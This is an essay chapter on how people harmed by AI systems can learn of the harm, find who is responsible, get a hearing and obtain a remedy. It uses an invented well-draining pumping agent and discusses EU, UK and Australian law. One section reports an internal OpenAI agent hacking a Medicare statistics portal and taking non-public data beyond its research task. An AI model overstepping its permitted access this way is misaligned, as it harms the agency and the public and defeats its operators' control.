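Suppose a well in the invented water case runs dry even though the agent passed its tests. Its owner needs someone who has to listen to her. Good values in the agent don't meet that need, because the developer or the company could change them without telling her.

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a similar position in his work on freedom. A slave with a kind master may live without interference, but he is still at the master's mercy, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. A right to object changes the well owner's position much as a lease changes a tenant's. The landlord may be just as unpleasant as before, but he can't evict the tenant just because his mood has changed.

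A parliament can repeal a right, but it has to do so in public, where the people who lose it can find out. The bigger problem is that a right does little for someone who can't use it. The well owner has to learn that the pumping emptied her well, find out who is responsible, get a hearing, and then obtain a remedy. If she can't complete one of these steps, the later ones don't help her.

### Learning about the harm

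The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes in *liability rules and standards* that people often struggle to prove, or even recognise, that an AI system harmed them. Its examples include discrimination by employers and lenders. A well owner whose tap runs dry may blame an old pump or a dry summer, but she can at least complain about nearby pumping without knowing that software planned it. A rejected job applicant is worse off because she sees only the rejection.

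Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will help some of these people by requiring organisations to tell them when a high-risk AI system is used to make, or help make, decisions about them. The duty covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment that delayed the Article 27 assessments also postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

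Even then, Article 26 won't help the well owners. The pumping agent makes decisions about boreholes, so the company would have nobody to inform.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent law. In November 2026, a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's approach, including the lack of a general duty on companies to report AI incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)). The government's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation, but this doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose what goes wrong. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) says that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

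The water company in the invented case could do much better at little cost by publishing the agent's plan each month, with a map of the predicted falls in the water level, and mailing a copy to every household on its list.

### Finding who is responsible

Many AI products combine models, data and software from several companies. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, use a hypothetical hospital to show how this can hide the cause of a harm:

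1. A company updates the speech-recognition model that doctors use to dictate notes. The new version is better overall but mishears a few medical terms from doctors with certain accents.
2. The mistakes enter the patients' electronic records.
3. Another company's model reads the records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it now misjudges the risk for some patients.
4. Doctors respond too slowly to patients who are in danger.

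The hospital sees that its sepsis model has stopped working well. The model's maker may not know about the speech-recognition update, or even that the speech company exists. Each company can plausibly blame another, and an injured patient may go from one support desk to the next without getting an answer.

Whether a fault is found and fixed depends partly on who owns the parts of the system. A firm that owns the whole chain can trace the fault more easily, but it has little reason to admit the fault and may blame the hospital's setup. If one firm owns only the models, the separate company that runs the patient records may notice when an update makes things worse. In a competitive market, the hospital can switch to another sepsis model, but the new one may depend on the same faulty notes.

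Hopkins and colleagues based this analysis on published research and company data, without interviews or real cases of redress. Their map of the supply chain also ends with users and consumers, so the well owner has no obvious place on it. She has less leverage than the hospital, since she can't threaten to take her business elsewhere.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for anyone to establish liability after someone is harmed. They propose better safety documentation, drawing on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

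An outsider shouldn't have to work out who was at fault before she can complain. In the invented case, the law could let her claim compensation from the water company, which runs the pumps, and leave the company to recover its money from the developer if the model was at fault.

### Getting a hearing

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow the rules. The complainant doesn't have to be a user or to have suffered any harm. This right has applied since 2 August 2026.

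However, the complaint must be about a breach of the Act, and a company can probably dry out a well without breaching it. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to any particular action.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, including those that manage the water supply. The well owner therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because nobody made a decision about her and the system is excluded anyway.

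Article 86 also takes effect on 2 August 2026, but people will probably get little use out of it before December 2027, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk have been postponed. Cuatrecasas identifies the postponed part of the Act as sections 1 to 3 of its third chapter. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act takes full effect only in 2028.

In the UK, data protection law lets people contest some significant decisions that a computer makes about them using their personal data. This goes further than a right to an explanation, but it may not help the well owners, because the pumping agent may hold no data about them.

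In *AI Has No Rights*, Hodel and Kotut (2025) propose a much wider right, based on the ideal that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. An operator would publish a statement of the system's purpose, risks and approach to alignment, then seek approval from everyone it expects the system to affect, including "indirect stakeholders", who are affected by other people's use of the system.

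People could complain if a system affected them without their approval, or in a way they hadn't approved. They would have to show that it affected them, and a political or aesthetic disagreement alone might not be enough. If the complaint succeeded, the operator could be fined, or have to change the system or stop using it.

Complaints could also move up the supply chain. In Hodel and Kotut's example, a teacher gets parents' approval to use a language model in class, and the parents later learn that the information about the model's environmental impact was wrong. The teacher stops using the model and files her own complaint against the company that supplied it, so the parents don't have to deal with the company themselves.

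Hodel and Kotut admit that universal approval is infeasible in practice, and they offer the idea as a way to rethink regulation. They suggest scoring a system by the share of affected people who approve it. In the invented case, the pumping agent would score 98 per cent if every customer approved it, even if every well household refused. The complaint mechanism is the more useful half of their proposal because a single household can bring a complaint. Future residents can neither approve a system nor show that it has affected them, so neither half would help them without a proxy.

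### Getting a remedy

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to a harm. The table applies them to the invented case.

| Response | For a household with a dry well | For a resident in fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse: stop the harm | Pump from another borehole | Pump less now, before she can ask |
| Repair: put things back as they were | Deepen the well | Not possible, because the aquifer takes two centuries to refill |
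| Reparation: pay compensation | Pay for bottled water and dead crops | Pay from a fund that somebody starts now |
| Prevention: avoid the harm in future | Change the agent's instructions | Change the agent's instructions |

A remedy has to be achievable, and the parties have to agree to it unless someone can compel them. The company can easily deepen a well. But it needs nothing from the household, so the well's owner will often need a court to make the company pay.

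Negligence law can help people who have no contract with whoever harmed them. The leading British case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), concerned a woman who said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe her a duty of care. Under this rule, people must take care not to injure anyone they *ought* to have in mind. The salience model would explain why a manager never thought about the neighbours, but the manager can't use that as an excuse.

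But a person can suffer a serious loss and still have no claim. In *Chasemore v Richards* (1859), the board of health in Croydon had sunk a well to supply the town, and the well reduced the flow of the river that drove a man's mill. He lost the case because English law gave him no right to water that was still seeping underground. People in England and Wales had no general right to claim for losses from someone else's pumping until Parliament created one in the Water Act 2003.

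Product liability law can let people claim compensation from the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury and for damage to property that they don't use only for work, even if they never bought or used the product. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

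In the invented case, a household might claim for a pump that burned out when the well ran dry. Claiming for the lost water would be harder, because it may count as a purely financial loss. The developer could also argue that its agent wasn't defective, since it followed the company's instructions. These claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, which is too soon for someone who loses her water in fifty years.

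Governments could also replace lawsuits with immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, or with schemes that compensate people without anyone having to prove fault. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares both with ordinary liability for AI agents. Immunity benefits the company, but it leaves the well owner worse off unless the audits keep her water running, because she loses her claim.

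A no-fault scheme suits her better. At the earlier price of $10,000 a well, a single payment of $6 from each customer would deepen all 60 wells that plan A dries out. But a company that pays the same amount whatever it does has little reason to protect wells, so the scheme should charge more to companies that cause more claims. LawAI, a research institute, similarly argues that companies have no reason to insure against harm to third parties if they don't expect to be liable for it.

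### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

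Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

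OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or anyone's personal information. The direct harm was therefore to the agency, but the millions of people who use Medicare were exposed to a risk they knew nothing about. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

The Australian government has a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre, but it still learned of the breach from OpenAI. It could then object much more easily than most outsiders could. OpenAI had built and operated the agent, so nobody had to trace a supply chain. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, and the company apologised. A patient who suspected a breach could hardly have taken the complaint to the chief executive.

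In November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", including on companies that fail to report incidents quickly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). It also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider a new offence for companies whose AI models cause harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. The review criticised when and how OpenAI disclosed the incident, and found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, didn't suit an incident like this (PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*).

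These measures are nearly all preventive, and most haven't been implemented yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that under the recommendations, officials should consider compulsory reporting, but there is no duty to report and no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason.

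European law might not have worked better. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still exempts AI systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that this exemption covers an internal agent, though the argument looks weaker once the agent has broken into somebody else's website.

### Guardians inside and outside the firm

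Dependent stakeholders usually need a more powerful guardian. In Australia, parts of the state played that role for patients, and the emails became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. Future residents need a guardian who will act without news coverage, because a slowly falling water table rarely gets any.

Regulators have the most useful powers. In the invented case, a water regulator could demand readings from the company and change its pumping licence, while the Welsh commissioner for future generations can only make recommendations. The regulator's duties would also come from a law that the company can't amend. But ministers usually set a regulator's budget and choose its head, and they depend on the votes of people who want cheap water.

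Courts are more independent, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case. In *Oposa v Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines let children sue over logging on behalf of their own generation and generations not yet born. The ruling let the case continue but didn't cancel any logging licences. In 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled partly in favour of young people who argued that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. They could sue because they expected to be alive to bear that burden. Children living above the invented aquifer could make a similar argument, and later residents would benefit if the children won.

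Campaign groups can prepare a case and pay for it, and they can complain under Article 85 without first finding a victim. But they choose their own causes, and they may never find a donor for a case about an aquifer under one small district.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a guardian inside a firm. Its trustees cannot own Anthropic shares directly, and they elect a majority of the company's board. The trust shares the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, which gives the trustees a reason to consider people who aren't born yet. The trustees can also influence the company before it releases a model, whereas a court usually gets involved after someone has been harmed.

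However, the trustees choose directors and don't decide what a model does about a particular well. In the design Anthropic published in 2023, the company and some large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's terms, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. Members of the public had neither power, and an outsider who writes to the trustees can't make them reply.

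The most reliable protection for future people could be a regulator with a legal duty to protect something specific, such as the level of an aquifer, if campaign groups can sue it for neglecting that duty. A trust inside the developer is a useful addition because it may catch problems that a regulator would see too late, but it would be a poor substitute because the firm's owners can change it.

### Complaints from the well organised

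People with time, education and lawyers complain more than others. Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell's *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (2016) reports an extreme case. In 2015, a single household made 6,852 of the 8,760 noise complaints that Reagan National Airport in Washington received. An official who redesigned flight paths based on the number of complaints would have been responding mostly to that household.

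Suppose a golf club in the invented case has its own well and several lawyers among its members. The club complains every week, so the company moves the pumping to a borehole beside a row of rented cottages, where nobody knows that the agent exists. The complaint route has made things worse for the people it was meant to help.

If the company closed the complaints route, the golf club's members could still telephone the company's chairman, but everyone else would lose their only way to object. A well-organised complainant can also help her neighbours if the company responds to her report of a dry well by checking all the others nearby.

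So the company should treat a complaint as a reason to measure something, not as a vote. Before moving any pumping, it should check the new plan against everyone on its list of affected people, which would have revealed the cottages. It should also look for harm where nobody has complained. If every three months it inspects a random 90 of the 900 wells within a kilometre of the boreholes, a street with ten failing wells has a 65 per cent chance of a visit in the first round and about 99 per cent within a year.

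Future residents can't file a complaint in time, but readings from a gauge in the aquifer could trigger an investigation on their behalf. The company's licence could require that whenever the water falls below a set level, the regulator opens the same investigation it would open for a household with a dry tap.
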